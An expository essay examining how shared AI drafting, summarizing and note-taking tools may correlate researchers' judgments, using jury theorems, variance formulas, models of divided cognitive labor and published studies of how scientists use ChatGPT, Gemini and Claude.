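# AI drafting, summarizing and note-taking tools and the independence of researchers' judgment

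## What is at stake when researchers write and read with AI

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini use large language models to draft, edit, summarize or take notes for a person. Many researchers now use one when they read and evaluate papers. This saves time and removes an obstacle for scientists who write in a second language, but it could make researchers' judgments less independent. Research depends on several people checking the same claim separately, so that if one makes a mistake, the others will probably catch it. If they all read and write through the same tool, they may make the same mistakes, and their agreement would then be weaker evidence than it appears.

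An independent judgment here means one that someone reaches without first seeing the answer of another judge or a shared source, so any errors in it are not copied from them. A researcher who talks with colleagues every day still judges a claim independently if she settles on her answer before she hears theirs.

### One review, and where an assistant can enter it

Suppose a researcher has a week to review the claim that a certain training method makes language models less likely to deceive their users. She will read ten papers, take notes, write a two-page assessment and score the claim from 1 (no support) to 5 (well established). Three colleagues at other institutions have the same task and the same papers.

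An AI assistant can help a researcher review a set of papers at six points. It can summarize the papers, in which case she knows them only through the summaries. Suppose one paper reports in an appendix that the effect vanished when the experimenters reworded their test questions. If the summary omits the appendix, she never weighs that result, however careful she is afterward. The assistant can take the notes, which determines what she has to work from later, when she no longer remembers the papers clearly. It can propose an outline, and so choose which questions to treat as the main ones. It can write the draft, so that she reads a finished argument before she has tried to make one. It can edit her own draft, which is mostly harmless, though changing "may reduce" to "reduces" makes her claim stronger. Finally, it can recommend a score, such as a 4, with a paragraph of reasons. She may accept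 the score or lower it to a 3 with the 4 still in mind.

Readers work out what they think in the steps before the verdict, although only delegating the verdict looks like handing over their judgment. *Doom Researching* (Adhikari, 2026) lists summarizing, comparing, planning, critique and drafting as the operations through which researchers normally build their understanding, and an AI assistant will do all of them on request. The paper is conceptual, and its only data are the author's experience with a thesis. He spent hours asking AI systems questions and had a vivid feeling of having researched something, but he could explain little of it unaided.

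Handing work to an AI tool is a form of what psychologists call cognitive offloading, which means using something outside the head, such as a notebook or a model, to reduce the mental work a task requires. Risko and Gilbert's review *Cognitive Offloading* (2016) gives everyday examples, such as tilting one's head to look at a rotated picture or setting a phone reminder for an appointment. The reminder does no harm. Whether offloading does harm depends on whether the person needed to do the work herself to judge well.

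That point is in dispute for writing. Tim Requarth, who writes about AI tools in science, sets out both positions in The Transmitter's *Betting blind on AI and the scientific mind*. On one view, writing is a form of thinking. A scientist drafting the aims page of a grant proposal may find that an argument she thought was sound has a gap in its reasoning, which better wording won't fix. On the other view, the benefit comes from expressing an idea in any form that someone can inspect, so talking with a colleague works as well as drafting, and perhaps talking with an AI system does too. If so, our reviewer might lose little by letting the assistant write, provided she argued with it first.

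### Why one model gives many people similar text

A large language model writes one token (a word or fragment of a word) at a time. It computes a probability for every possible next token given the text so far, picks one according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. Developers first fit the probabilities to a large body of existing writing, then adjust them in post-training, using example answers and comparisons that mark one answer as better than another.

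Two people who ask one model the same question therefore get answers drawn from the same probabilities. The model selects words partly at random, so the answers are seldom identical, but common continuations turn up often and rare ones hardly ever. Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2025), in *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought*, attribute this smoothing over of outliers to the training objective itself.

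Post-training usually narrows the range further. People who compare answers tend to prefer the more typical one even when both are equally correct, and according to *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026), a system that learned their preferences perfectly would keep that bias. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, measured the narrowing in Olmo 3, a family of open models with a released copy from each training stage. They generated sixteen answers per prompt on fifteen kinds of task. The two fully post-trained versions kept 38 and 34 percent of the original model's variety of meaning, while variety of wording held steady or rose. Versions that skipped the example answers and the comparisons kept 93 percent. This is a problem for the four reviewers because their summaries could read quite differently and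 still make the same points. The narrowing is not inevitable, however, since *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* also found models whose output was more varied than the human text they were meant to match.

Reviewers may not escape the problem by using rival companies' models. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) compared 25 models' answers to open-ended prompts and found average similarities between models of 0.71 to 0.82, on a scale where answers to unrelated prompts scored between 0.1 and 0.2. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that this baseline is too low, because two answers to the same prompt share a topic and a format whatever ideas they express. Among pairs of answers with different ideas, 20 to 32 percent passed the 0.8 mark that Jiang and colleagues treated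 as convergence. The original pairs passed that mark two to three times as often, so some effect remains after the correction. In a new sample of 750 metaphors about time from 15 models, 80.5 percent compared time to a river. But neither team collected metaphors from people, who may well choose a river too, and Schaeffer and colleagues could reliably increase the variety by changing the prompt.

### Three losses that can occur separately

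Three things might go wrong when a researcher uses an AI tool to review ten papers. She may understand the papers less well, the tool's text may move her opinion toward the view it supports, and her assessment may end up resembling her colleagues'. Discussions of AI in research often treat these as one problem, but each can happen without the other two.

Using AI can weaken people's understanding even of questions with right answers, where there is no opinion to influence. In January 2026 Anthropic, which develops Claude, published a randomized trial with software developers who had to learn an unfamiliar code library. Those who used an AI assistant averaged 50 percent on a quiz afterward, against 67 percent for those who coded by hand, and the gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code.

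Using AI does not always reduce learning. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) reports an experiment in which access to AI raised students' test scores. A learning session without AI produced a large gain. Access to AI increased that gain by roughly a quarter, and some of the difference remained a week later. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) compares several such trials. People who asked the assistant to explain things tended to keep or gain knowledge, while those who had it do the work tended to learn less. However, the participants chose how to use the tool, so the keener learners may have been the ones who asked more questions.

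An AI writing assistant can change a writer's opinions even when the writer loses no knowledge. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. Some wrote alone, while others received suggestions from a model configured to argue either that it is good or that it is bad. In a survey afterward, each assisted group leaned toward its own assistant's side, although participants had on average written 63 percent of their sentences without accepting any suggestion. Most participants thought the suggestions were balanced. Jakesch and colleagues used the term latent persuasion for a change in a writer's opinion caused by a tool that suggests some views more often than others, whether or not anyone intends it. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes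 on Societal Issues* reports two later preregistered experiments with 2,582 people, in which attitudes also converged toward the assistant's position.

In the experiment by Jakesch and colleagues, the two assistants favored opposite views, so the assisted writers' views diverged overall. If everyone had used the same assistant, their views would have converged. Whether persuasion makes people's views more alike depends on how many different tools are in use and how much the tools' leanings differ.

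A researcher can also understand the material, hold her own opinion of it and still produce work much like everyone else's. Homogenization is growing similarity between different people's work. Cao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) stress in *The convergence paradox* that it is a property of a set of outputs and not of any one mind, so a researcher cannot find it by rereading her own assessment.

Suppose our reviewer had let an assistant choose ten of thirty papers, then read those ten closely and without help. Alemohammad, Zhang and colleagues tested this kind of choice in *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?* (2026). They gave eleven models from three companies random panels of thirty real papers on knowledge distillation (training one model to imitate another), disguised the authors and hid the citation counts, and let each model cite at most ten papers. The most-cited tenth of the papers received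 23 to 30 percent of the citations, compared with about 16 percent if the models had chosen at random, and the models largely agreed on which papers those were. Eight human experts who saw the same panels showed no comparable shared preference. The human comparison is limited because one expert completed 41 of the 53 panels, and the whole test covers a single topic. The pattern may also differ outside the test, since *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (2026) found that scientists who adopted language models cited a more diverse set of works.

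These losses do not harm a field equally. When four reviewers each misunderstand the papers in their own way, their reviews are worse, but an editor can see from their scattered scores that something is wrong. If all four instead work from a summary that omits the seventh paper's appendix, they will make the same error and agree with one another. Careful reviewers of good evidence should also reach similar conclusions, so an editor who sees four scores of 4 cannot tell from the scores whether the agreement came from the evidence or the summary.

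### Alignment research and the missing answer key

The claim in the example belongs to alignment research, the study of how to build AI systems that act in line with the goals and values of the people responsible for them, and of how to tell whether a given system does so. The second problem is often harder. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, distinguishes crisp tasks from fuzzy ones. Experts agree on the criteria for success at a crisp task, such as proving a theorem, but a fuzzy task has no such criteria, so reasonable experts may differ over whether someone has done it well.

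Researchers can run a benchmark to check whether training made a model more capable, but they cannot safely give a powerful model the chance to do serious harm to see whether it would. They rely on proxies instead, such as asking the model questions meant to expose dishonesty, examining its internal activity, or trying a technique on a weaker and safer model. A person then has to judge what the results imply about the powerful model, with no known correct answer to check that judgment against.

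Other sciences have recovered from many bad judgments because later work exposed them. Nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted a luminiferous aether, a supposed medium for light waves, until the Michelson-Morley experiment of 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905 led them to abandon it. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment research cannot rely on such slow correction, since an overly optimistic assessment could lead a developer to release a dangerous system before anyone finds the error. They also warn that ten experiments that share an assumption do not give ten independent reasons for confidence, even if each is sound within its stated uncertainty, and that AI systems with common training data make the results still more correlated. They describe what could go wrong but do not estimate how often it does.

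Some alignment work can be scored objectively. In August 2026 Anthropic described automated researchers that try to fix one known alignment failure at a time, with a benchmark to test whether each fix works. Somebody must still judge whether the benchmark measures the right thing. On more open questions, expert opinion is the only standard available. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests how well models choose between AI safety research proposals, and the models could be scored only against the preferences of experienced researchers. Those researchers scored the proposals alone, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and then revised their scores. Their estimated agreement before discussion was 53 percent. The discussions revealed real differences over whether a technique would work, and also cases in which one person had misread the proposal. Such misreadings come to light only when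 someone else has read the text separately.

### What different kinds of evidence can show

Theory, mostly the arithmetic of combining judgments, shows how much a group loses if its members' errors are correlated, but not whether they are. Usage records and surveys show who uses assistants and for what. They are weaker evidence of how that use affects thinking, because people misjudge their own learning. Requarth's essay in The Transmitter describes a study in which participants learned painters' styles far better from mixed examples, yet 78 percent said that studying one painter at a time had worked as well or better. Controlled experiments can establish causes, but they often use students or paid volunteers on short tasks. The published record covers large numbers of working scientists, but those who adopt the tools may differ from those who do not. Tests of models as judges can reveal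 whether models err on the same cases, which matters to the extent that people rely on them. Documented cases from alignment research show that something has happened in practice, but not how often. The most direct experiment would assign established scientists either to write their own grant proposals or to leave the writing to AI, and then follow their careers for a decade. Requarth thinks this experiment is nearly impossible to run well, because nobody could randomize enough established scientists and follow them for that long.

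## Why a group needs judgments that fail separately

A group can be right more often than any of its members, but only if the members tend to make mistakes on different questions. The mathematics behind this is more than two centuries old and mostly simple. It also shows how accurate a shared AI assistant must be for a group to do better by following it than by judging separately.

### The jury theorem and the break-even point

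In 1785 the French mathematician and philosopher Condorcet studied groups that choose between two answers by majority vote. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) gives his result in modern form. Suppose every member has the same chance of being right, that this chance is above one half, and that members are right or wrong independently, so that learning of one member's mistake gives no hint about anyone else's. Then, as the group grows, the chance that the majority is right rises and approaches certainty (counting only odd-sized groups, which cannot tie).

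If eleven reviewers each have a 70 percent chance of correctly judging whether the evidence supports a claim, and their errors are independent, the chance that exactly k of them are right is C(11,k) × 0.7^k × 0.3^(11−k), where C(11,k) is the number of ways to choose k reviewers from eleven. Adding this up for k from six to eleven gives a probability of about 0.92 that the majority is right. The majority is therefore wrong about once in thirteen times, compared with three times in ten for each reviewer.

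If all eleven reviewers follow an AI assistant that is right 80 percent of the time, each reviewer's accuracy rises by ten points, but the group's falls from 92 percent to 80, because eleven copies of a verdict contain no more information than one. If the assistant had raised each reviewer's accuracy to 80 percent while their errors stayed independent, the majority would have been right 99 percent of the time.

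The shared tool helps this group only if it is right more than about 92 percent of the time. The break-even point depends on the size of the group:

| Independent reviewers, each right 70% of the time | Majority right (the accuracy a shared tool must exceed) |
|---|---|
| 3 | 78% |
| 5 | 84% |
| 11 | 92% |
| 25 | 98% |

A tool that is right 80 percent of the time would therefore beat a panel of three people judging alone but lose to a panel of five. Many journals and conferences use panels of about three. An assistant could improve the decision on almost every paper and still harm a field in which dozens of people eventually check an important claim.

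Reviewers will rarely all follow a tool. If one of the eleven adopts the tool's verdicts, and the tool's errors are unrelated to those of the other ten reviewers, the majority is right 93 percent of the time, slightly more often than before. With three followers, the figure falls to 90 percent. With five, it falls to 82 percent, because those five votes are always the same and the tool's answer needs only one more for a majority.

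### Independence given the truth

Independent reviewers can agree most of the time, and a field in which everyone accepts a well-supported result is working as it should. If two reviewers are each right on 90 percent of claims, whether sound or unsound, and their errors are unrelated, they will give the same verdict on 82 percent, with both right on 81 percent and both wrong on 1 percent. Their verdicts are correlated because both follow the truth. The theorem requires the verdicts to be independent only once the true answer is fixed. Among sound claims, for example, one reviewer's mistake must not make the other's more likely. When these two reviewers agree, they are right 81 times out of 82. If both had copied one source that is right 90 percent of the time, they would always agree and be wrong one time in ten.

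Even independence given the truth is a strong assumption, because people who never communicate can still be misled by the same things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry points out that a secret ballot does not make votes independent. Voters share evidence, concepts and methods, and sometimes a hot, noisy room, and anything that misleads one of them probably misleads others. Dietrich and List therefore built a jury model in which jurors are independent only given the body of evidence they have all seen. If that evidence is misleading, adding jurors does not help.

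An AI summary adds another common cause, between the evidence and the reviewers. Suppose eleven reviewers work from the same summary. In five reviews out of six, the summary is faithful and each reviewer has an 80 percent chance of being right. In the sixth, it leaves out something crucial and the chance drops to 20 percent. Each reviewer is still right 70 percent of the time overall, as before, but the majority is now right only 83 percent of the time. A thousand reviewers would do hardly any better, because the majority can't be right more often than the summary is faithful. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) proved more generally, under assumptions they consider defensible, that large groups do better than small ones but remain fallible.

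### What ten correlated opinions are worth

Many research judgments are matters of degree, such as scores, forecasts and estimates of effect size. For these, the useful quantity is the variance of the group's average, which measures how far that average typically falls from its expected value.

Suppose n people each make an estimate whose error has variance σ², and the errors of any two people have correlation ρ (0 if they are unrelated, 1 if they are identical up to scale). The variance of the sum of the estimates has n terms of σ², one for each person, and n(n−1) terms of ρσ², one for each ordered pair. Dividing by n² turns the sum into an average:

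variance of the average = [nσ² + n(n−1)ρσ²] / n² = σ²[ρ + (1−ρ)/n]

As n grows, the second term in the brackets shrinks toward zero but ρ stays the same, so the variance never falls below ρσ², however many people join.

Dividing σ², the variance of one person's estimate, by this result gives the effective number of judgments, n/(1+(n−1)ρ), which is the number of fully independent judgments equivalent to the n correlated ones. With a correlation of 0.5, ten judgments are equivalent to 10/5.5, or about 1.8, independent ones, and a hundred are equivalent to just under 2.

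Here too, an assistant can make each person's judgment more accurate while making the group's average less accurate. If ten people judge independently, each with a variance (σ²) of 1, their average has a variance of 0.1. If an assistant halves each person's variance to 0.5 but raises the correlation between their judgments from 0 to 0.5, the variance of the average becomes 0.5 × (0.5 + 0.05) = 0.275, nearly three times what it was. At that correlation, the assistant would have to cut each person's variance by about 82 percent to keep the variance of the average at 0.1.

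But this comparison assumes that people's errors start out unrelated, and the errors of researchers who attended the same graduate programs and read the same journals are already partly correlated. If that correlation was 0.3, the assistant lowers the group's variance from 0.37 to 0.275. In this example, the assistant raises the group's variance only if the original correlation was below about 0.19. Arguments about AI and independence often leave out this starting correlation, although it can reverse the conclusion. Researchers can find it only by measuring it, ideally on questions with known answers.

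The formula also leaves out any bias that everyone shares. If ten reviewers all overrate a method by the same amount, their average will be too high by that amount, however small its variance.

### When estimates converge

A related identity, which the social scientist Scott Page calls the diversity prediction theorem, applies to a single set of estimates. As stated in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues, 2011), the squared error of the group's average equals the average squared error of the individuals minus the group's diversity, which is the variance of the estimates around their own average.

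Suppose a training method really reduces deception by 10 percentage points, and four reviewers estimate 4, 8, 12 and 20. Their average is 11. The individual squared errors average 36, the diversity is 35, and the group's squared error is 1. After reading one AI summary, they instead estimate 13, 14, 14 and 15. The individual squared errors now average 16.5, down from 36, but diversity has fallen from 35 to 0.5 and the group's squared error has risen from 1 to 16.

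The theorem shows that when a group loses diversity, its average individual error must fall by the same amount for the group to stay as accurate. Because the theorem is true of any set of numbers, it cannot show that a group should seek diversity for its own sake. A wild guess, for example, increases both diversity and average individual error.

Page and Lu Hong published a different and more contested result in 2004. In their model, a randomly chosen group of problem solvers outperformed a group of the best individual solvers, which they summarized as "diversity trumps ability." The mathematician Abigail Thompson objected in 2014 that the theorem's assumptions come close to containing its conclusion. They guarantee that wherever one solver gets stuck short of the best answer, some other solver can make progress. In the limit the theorem considers, the "best" group consists of copies of one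 solver, who sometimes gets stuck, while a large random group includes every kind of solver. Copies do add nothing, as the jury theorem already implies. But real experts are not copies of one another, so the result doesn't show that a random group of researchers would beat a group of experts.

Lorenz and colleagues tested how much contact it takes to make people's estimates converge. In Zurich, 144 students sat in isolated cubicles, twelve to a session, and could not talk to each other. They answered six factual questions, such as how many murders Switzerland registered in 2006, five times each. They earned money for answers close to the truth but nothing for agreeing with each other. Between rounds, depending on the question, they saw the group's average, everyone's individual answers, or nothing.

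Seeing other people's answers was enough to sharply reduce the diversity of the students' estimates, but it did not significantly reduce the group's error. The estimates also shifted so that the true value was closer to the edge of their range, which would have given someone consulting the group a worse idea of where the truth lay. The students who saw others' answers became more confident than those who did not.

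The paper's title suggests more damage than the experiment found. The group's error, measured on a logarithmic scale, fell slightly under social influence. Most students had guessed too low, but a few enormous guesses raised the average they saw, which drew their estimates up toward the truth. In *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022) reanalyzed four experiments with 2,885 participants. Groups did better with unequal influence among members when the first estimates included a few extreme values, and with equal influence when the estimates were closer to a bell curve. A shared assistant is an extreme case of unequal influence, so it could help a group whose members sometimes make wild errors. It is less likely to help reviewers who score on a scale from 1 to 5, because that scale leaves little room for such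 errors.

### Dividing the work and sharing results

Besides answering a single question together, researchers in a field have to choose which approaches to try, and those choices can hold the field back even if every researcher judges correctly.

In *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, Kitcher (1990) imagines chemists who want the structure of a very important molecule. They can use X-ray crystallography or build models by guesswork, and everyone agrees that a chemist working alone has a better chance with crystallography. Because they are all rational, they all choose crystallography, and they still haven't found the structure. In one version of his model, n people working on a method succeed with probability p(1 − e^(−kn)), where p is the method's chance of success with unlimited effort and k measures how quickly it responds to extra workers. Each additional worker therefore raises the method's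 chance of success by less than the one before.

With 20 chemists, k at 0.1, and p at 0.6 for crystallography and 0.3 for model building, the group has a 52 percent chance of success if everyone works on crystallography. The chance rises to 59 percent if seven of them build models instead. Kitcher makes the same point about real cases, such as continental drift. Most geologists had good grounds to reject the theory in the 1920s and 1930s, but geology was still better off because a few, such as Alexander du Toit, kept working on it.

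An assistant that gives each researcher the most promising suggestion could reproduce Kitcher's problem without giving anyone bad advice. In *Diversifying Personalized Research Ideation against AI-Induced Homogenization*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave a model the biographies and publication titles of 24 AI researchers and asked it for one research direction for each. The overlap was small, but even in a group of this size two pairs received near-duplicates, both on measuring uncertainty in medical image analysis.

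The way science gives credit offers some protection against researchers crowding into the same program. Michael Strevens argues in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (2003) that giving credit only to the first discoverer spreads researchers across programs in a way that benefits society. A scientist who joins a crowded program will probably win nothing, so a less promising one with fewer competitors can be the better choice. How well this works is uncertain. Michael Weisberg reports on a project page called *Division of Cognitive Labor* that when he and Ryan Muldoon slightly weakened two key assumptions in Kitcher's and Strevens's models, the models behaved in qualitatively different ways.

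Sharing results too quickly can also end exploration early. Zollman (2007), in *The communication structure of epistemic communities*, simulated researchers choosing between two options, such as two drugs. The old drug works half the time. The new one works 50.1 percent of the time, but the researchers do not know whether it is better or worse than the old one. In each round they try the drug they currently favor, see their own results and those of the colleagues they are connected to, and update their beliefs by Bayes's rule. When everyone sees everyone's results, an early run of bad luck with the new drug can lead them all to switch to the old one, and then nobody learns anything more about the new one. If each researcher sees only two neighbors' results, some are likely to miss the bad luck and continue testing the new drug. This sparser network takes longer to settle on a drug but more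 often settles on the better one.

This result holds only under narrow conditions. Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor reran the simulations for *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (2017) with groups of 4 to 100 researchers, larger and smaller batches of data, and success rates for the better option from 50.1 to 70 percent. Less communication helped only when there were few researchers, little data per round and almost no difference between the options. Otherwise it slowed learning. Wu and O'Connor add in *How should we promote transient diversity in science?* (2023) that the mechanisms that maintain diversity can also do harm by delaying agreement on theories that work.

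A tool that brings every researcher the latest results at once moves a field toward the fully connected network. These models suggest that this helps with most questions. The exception is a young field with few groups, small experiments and subtle effects, which describes parts of alignment research. The simulated researchers in Zollman's model exchange raw results and interpret them correctly. If they exchanged summaries instead, one bad summary could mislead the whole group, as a run of unlucky results can in his model.

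### Illusions of understanding

In Zollman's simulations, the researchers cannot see that they have stopped exploring too soon. *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research* (Messeri and Crockett, 2024), a perspective article in *Nature*, argues that AI tools could leave real scientists similarly unaware. It groups the uses scientists have proposed for AI into four roles: an "Oracle" that searches and summarizes the literature, an "Arbiter" that evaluates papers and proposals, one role that generates data, and one that analyzes it.

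Messeri and Crockett argue that because nobody can know everything, people rely on others' knowledge and easily mistake it for their own. In experiments, people who had searched the internet for explanations overestimated how much they themselves understood. Messeri and Crockett expect scientists to be especially ready to trust AI tools, which appear objective and able to make up for human limits.

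If many scientists come to rely on the same tools, research that suits the tools will multiply because it is faster and cheaper. Messeri and Crockett call the result a monoculture of knowing, after the growing of a single crop, which is efficient but vulnerable to disease. Scientists in a monoculture may believe they are exploring every testable hypothesis when they are exploring only the ones that AI is good at testing. A second kind, a monoculture of knowers, arises when a tool replaces people with different backgrounds and its output is treated as free of any standpoint, although it reflects the tool's training data and developers. Having skilled users does not solve the problem, because they too will produce more of the work the tools make easy.

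In the formulas, correlated errors make a group's agreement weaker evidence, but a group that knew how correlated its errors were could allow for this. Messeri and Crockett describe people who do not know this about their errors, and who become more confident as they produce more. The Zurich students, who were more confident but no more accurate, are a small example of this.

The argument is still a prediction, and much of its psychological evidence comes from ordinary people looking up explanations rather than scientists working in their own specialty. Messeri and Crockett acknowledge that some uses carry little risk, such as having AI write code the researcher could have written. AI also does not have to narrow the range of methods. Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, found that one coding agent used as wide a variety of methods as human teams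 analyzing the same data, and another used a wider variety. Whether the range of topics has narrowed is a separate question that researchers can settle only by examining the published record.

### When the shared source is better

Science already depends on shared sources. Chemists look up atomic weights in the same tables, and thousands of researchers run their statistics through a few software packages. If every chemist measured atomic weights herself, the errors would be independent, but chemistry would be worse. A reference table is accurate enough that the benefit of sharing it far outweighs the loss of independence, and when someone finds a mistake in it, one correction reaches everyone who uses it.

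An AI assistant could earn the same position. For a panel of three, it may already be the better judge, and it may be the only participant to notice something the human reviewers all tend to miss. It can also give each reviewer more to consider. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a similar point about discussion, which gives each person more sources while making people's sources more alike. If an assistant points four reviewers to an appendix they would all have skipped, their reviews become both more similar and better. The time it saves could also allow for more reviewers.

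The models also leave out the exchange of reasons, which strengthens the case for separate reading. Condorcet's jurors vote without giving reasons, so a lone juror who is right is outvoted. A reviewer who finds a fatal result in an appendix can show it to the others and change their minds, so the group needs only one person to find it. If each of eleven reviewers has a 20 percent chance of noticing the result on her own, there is a 91 percent chance that at least one of them will. A shared summary that replaced their reading would have to include such results about 91 percent of the time to do as well, so it could be much more reliable than any one reviewer and still make the group more likely to miss them.

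Whether an AI tool improves a group's judgment depends on how accurate the tool is and how strongly its users' errors correlate. Chemists can test a table of atomic weights against new measurements, but on the open questions of alignment research, the only standard is expert opinion. If the experts formed their opinions with the tool's help, their agreement with it cannot show that it is accurate enough to make up for the correlated errors.

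## How researchers use these tools and what they report

How well these models of group judgment describe real science depends on how many researchers use AI assistants and for which parts of their work. The companies that run the assistants have the best records of this use. Between September and November 2026, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each published a study of how scientists use their products.

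### What the usage records contain

In *Science at the Frontier* (2026), Liao, Shan and Chatterji studied 1,819 academic scientists who had joined a free plan called ChatGPT for Academic Researchers. Shan and Chatterji work for OpenAI, and Liao, of the University of California, Berkeley, is a paid OpenAI contractor. OpenAI had announced in *Accelerating scientific discovery with ChatGPT for Academic Researchers* (2026) that it would pick the first group by lottery from eligible applicants. A lottery makes the group typical of those applicants, but they wanted the tool and may differ from other scientists.

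These scientists sent 580,186 messages about scientific work between August 20 and September 22, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Survey Finds 97.6% of Respondents Expect AI to Speed Discovery* (2026). For the average scientist, 27.7 percent of these messages involved reading and acquiring knowledge, and 26.9 percent involved writing and communication. Requests for ChatGPT to carry out a whole research project by itself made up 0.4 percent.

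Most of the use is therefore in summarizing and drafting, where a shared source could enter a review early. But these figures are shares of messages to ChatGPT, and nobody knows what share of a scientist's reading they represent. Someone who reads forty papers unaided and asks about one still adds to the count of messages about reading. The category also includes both questions about unfamiliar terms and requests for summaries of papers the researcher will never open, and only the summaries replace reading.

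The participants were heavy users, each sending about 66 scientific messages a week. In January, OpenAI (2026) had counted 1.3 million people, including students and engineers, who sent 8.4 million messages a week on advanced science and mathematics, or about six and a half each. The two counts may define a scientific message differently, but the tenfold gap suggests that the study's participants were enthusiasts.

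Many of them also used ChatGPT to decide what to study. Sixty-eight percent sent at least three messages about exploring or refining research ideas, according to *科学家拿AI干什么？* (2026), an account of the study by the Chinese technology outlet 智东西. In about 36 percent of such messages, the scientist asked ChatGPT to improve an idea she already had, in 35 percent she gave it a specific problem to work on, and in 23 percent she asked it to propose the research question. Liao and colleagues found that scientists often asked for proposals while still exploring directions, but usually supplied the idea themselves once they were developing a particular question.

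ChatGPT's suggestions thus come in at the stage where Kitcher's chemists all chose crystallography. In *58万条ChatGPT消息揭示科学家如何使用AI* (许, 2026), a Chinese news story about the study, research integrity consultant Elisabeth Bik warns that research could cluster on the same popular topics. Liao replies, in effect, that nobody has the data yet, since it is unknown how many of the AI's ideas end up in finished papers.

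More than a quarter of the scientists used ChatGPT to assess manuscripts, 许 reports, although many journals restrict or forbid this in peer review. They could have used it to check one statistic or adopted its whole assessment. Even in the second case, the earlier example of eleven reviewers suggests that a group loses little accuracy when about a quarter of its members follow one tool. A bigger problem is that editors may not know which reviewers used a tool, or which one. Sebastian Porsdam Mann, an ethicist at the University of Copenhagen, told reporters that most journals let authors use AI if they declare it, but that few authors do. If reviewers don't declare it either, an editor who receives several reports that agree cannot tell which to discount.

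*AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) combined 15 million interactions with Gemini, an inventory of more than 2,600 specialized scientific models, and a survey of over 600 scientists. The team came mostly from Google and Google DeepMind, with collaborators at MIT and other universities. Not all of the interactions came from scientists, so the team removed those related to leisure and education, kept only those linked to occupations in which research is concentrated, and then used a classifier to pick out the scientific work.

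Nearly half of the surveyed scientists said they used AI every day, and they estimated that it saved them almost seven hours a week. In principle, the time saved could allow more people to check each claim, but these scientists spent most of it on more research, producing more claims. They reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses. They also reported more insights from other fields, which would increase the variety of research, and a shift toward safer questions, which would reduce it.

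Anthropic analyzed about 207,000 research sessions with Claude in *AI for scientific discovery* (2026). Scientists used Claude most for tasks that models already do well and less for the problems they called hardest, according to Business Science Daily's *AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026). Messeri and Crockett predicted that work suited to the tools would multiply, and one would expect this pattern early on if they were right. One would also expect it if scientists were using the tool sensibly, since handing over the easy work may give them more time for the hard problems.

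All three companies collected data on their own customers. CSTEPS, a research center at Arizona State University, surveyed a nationally representative sample of 232 science and engineering faculty at US universities. It found that 65 percent used generative AI in teaching or research, and 20 percent in both. In research, 40 percent used it for writing, reviewing or editing. About a third used it for neither teaching nor research, so a typical panel at that time would have included people who worked without it.

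### What a follow-up rate measures

Liao and colleagues also measured how often scientists followed up on an answer. According to EconoTimes, a request had a follow-up if the scientist's next message about a scientific task, in the same conversation and within seven days, asked for clarification, checking or revision. The average scientist followed up on 31.8 percent of requests. 智东西 reports that the rate was 38 percent for writing and communication, and 34 percent each for research software and for analyzing evidence and theory. Within a given type of task, scientists followed up more often when the request called for more expertise. They may have checked more where errors are harder to see, or those answers may have needed more correction.

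The true rate of checking could be well above or below a third. Counting follow-up messages misses scientists who check an answer by comparing the summary with the original paper, running the code or asking a colleague. It also includes requests such as "make this shorter", which don't check the answer.

Asking a tool to check its work may also add very little independence. If our reviewer asks ChatGPT whether its summary left out anything important, the answer comes from the same model and may well miss the same appendix. If the errors in the two answers have a correlation of 0.8, the formula for the effective number of judgments counts them as 2/1.8, or about 1.1, independent judgments. Reading the appendix herself would help her review more, but OpenAI's figures wouldn't record it.

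Scientists appear to do a lot of checking outside the chat window. Of the 251 participants who answered the OpenAI survey, 45.4 percent named the time it takes to check and correct output as a difficulty, more than named any other difficulty. Scientists in Google's survey also reported spending substantial time on verification. These answers don't show how many errors they catch, which researchers could measure by planting known errors in the output.

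Data on the broader public show a similar mixture of control and trust. In spring 2026 Anthropic let three outside groups study its usage data without reading the conversations. One group, the Social and Language Technologies Lab at Stanford University, found that people set the direction in nearly three-quarters of conversations and usually adapted Claude's output instead of using it word for word. Few of these users were doing research. People who adapt a text may also still accept its claims. A reviewer, for example, can rewrite every sentence of a draft but keep its argument, choice of evidence and omissions.

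Checking AI output is hardest for people working outside their specialty, which is where some scientists use AI most. O'Brien (2025), in *How Scientists Use Large Language Models to Program*, interviewed scientists at a research university and reviewed logs of their AI use. They often used code-generating models to look things up in unfamiliar programming languages and libraries. O'Brien warns that generated code could set the parameters of an analysis without the scientist realizing it. For example, a model might write a script that drops all data points more than three standard deviations from the mean. The script runs without an error message, so nothing prompts the scientist to check whether the cutoff suits her data. If four laboratories use the same model to write a similar script, they may all drop the same kind of data point and take their matching results as confirmation.

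### What people report about their own thinking

Surveys can collect information about users' thinking that logs don't record. The best-known is *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (2025), by Hao-Ping Lee and colleagues, of Carnegie Mellon University and Microsoft Research. The researchers surveyed 319 knowledge workers, people whose jobs consist mainly of handling information, who described 936 occasions when they had used generative AI at work. For each occasion, the workers reported whether they had thought critically and how much effort that took, and rated their confidence in the AI and in their own ability to do the task.

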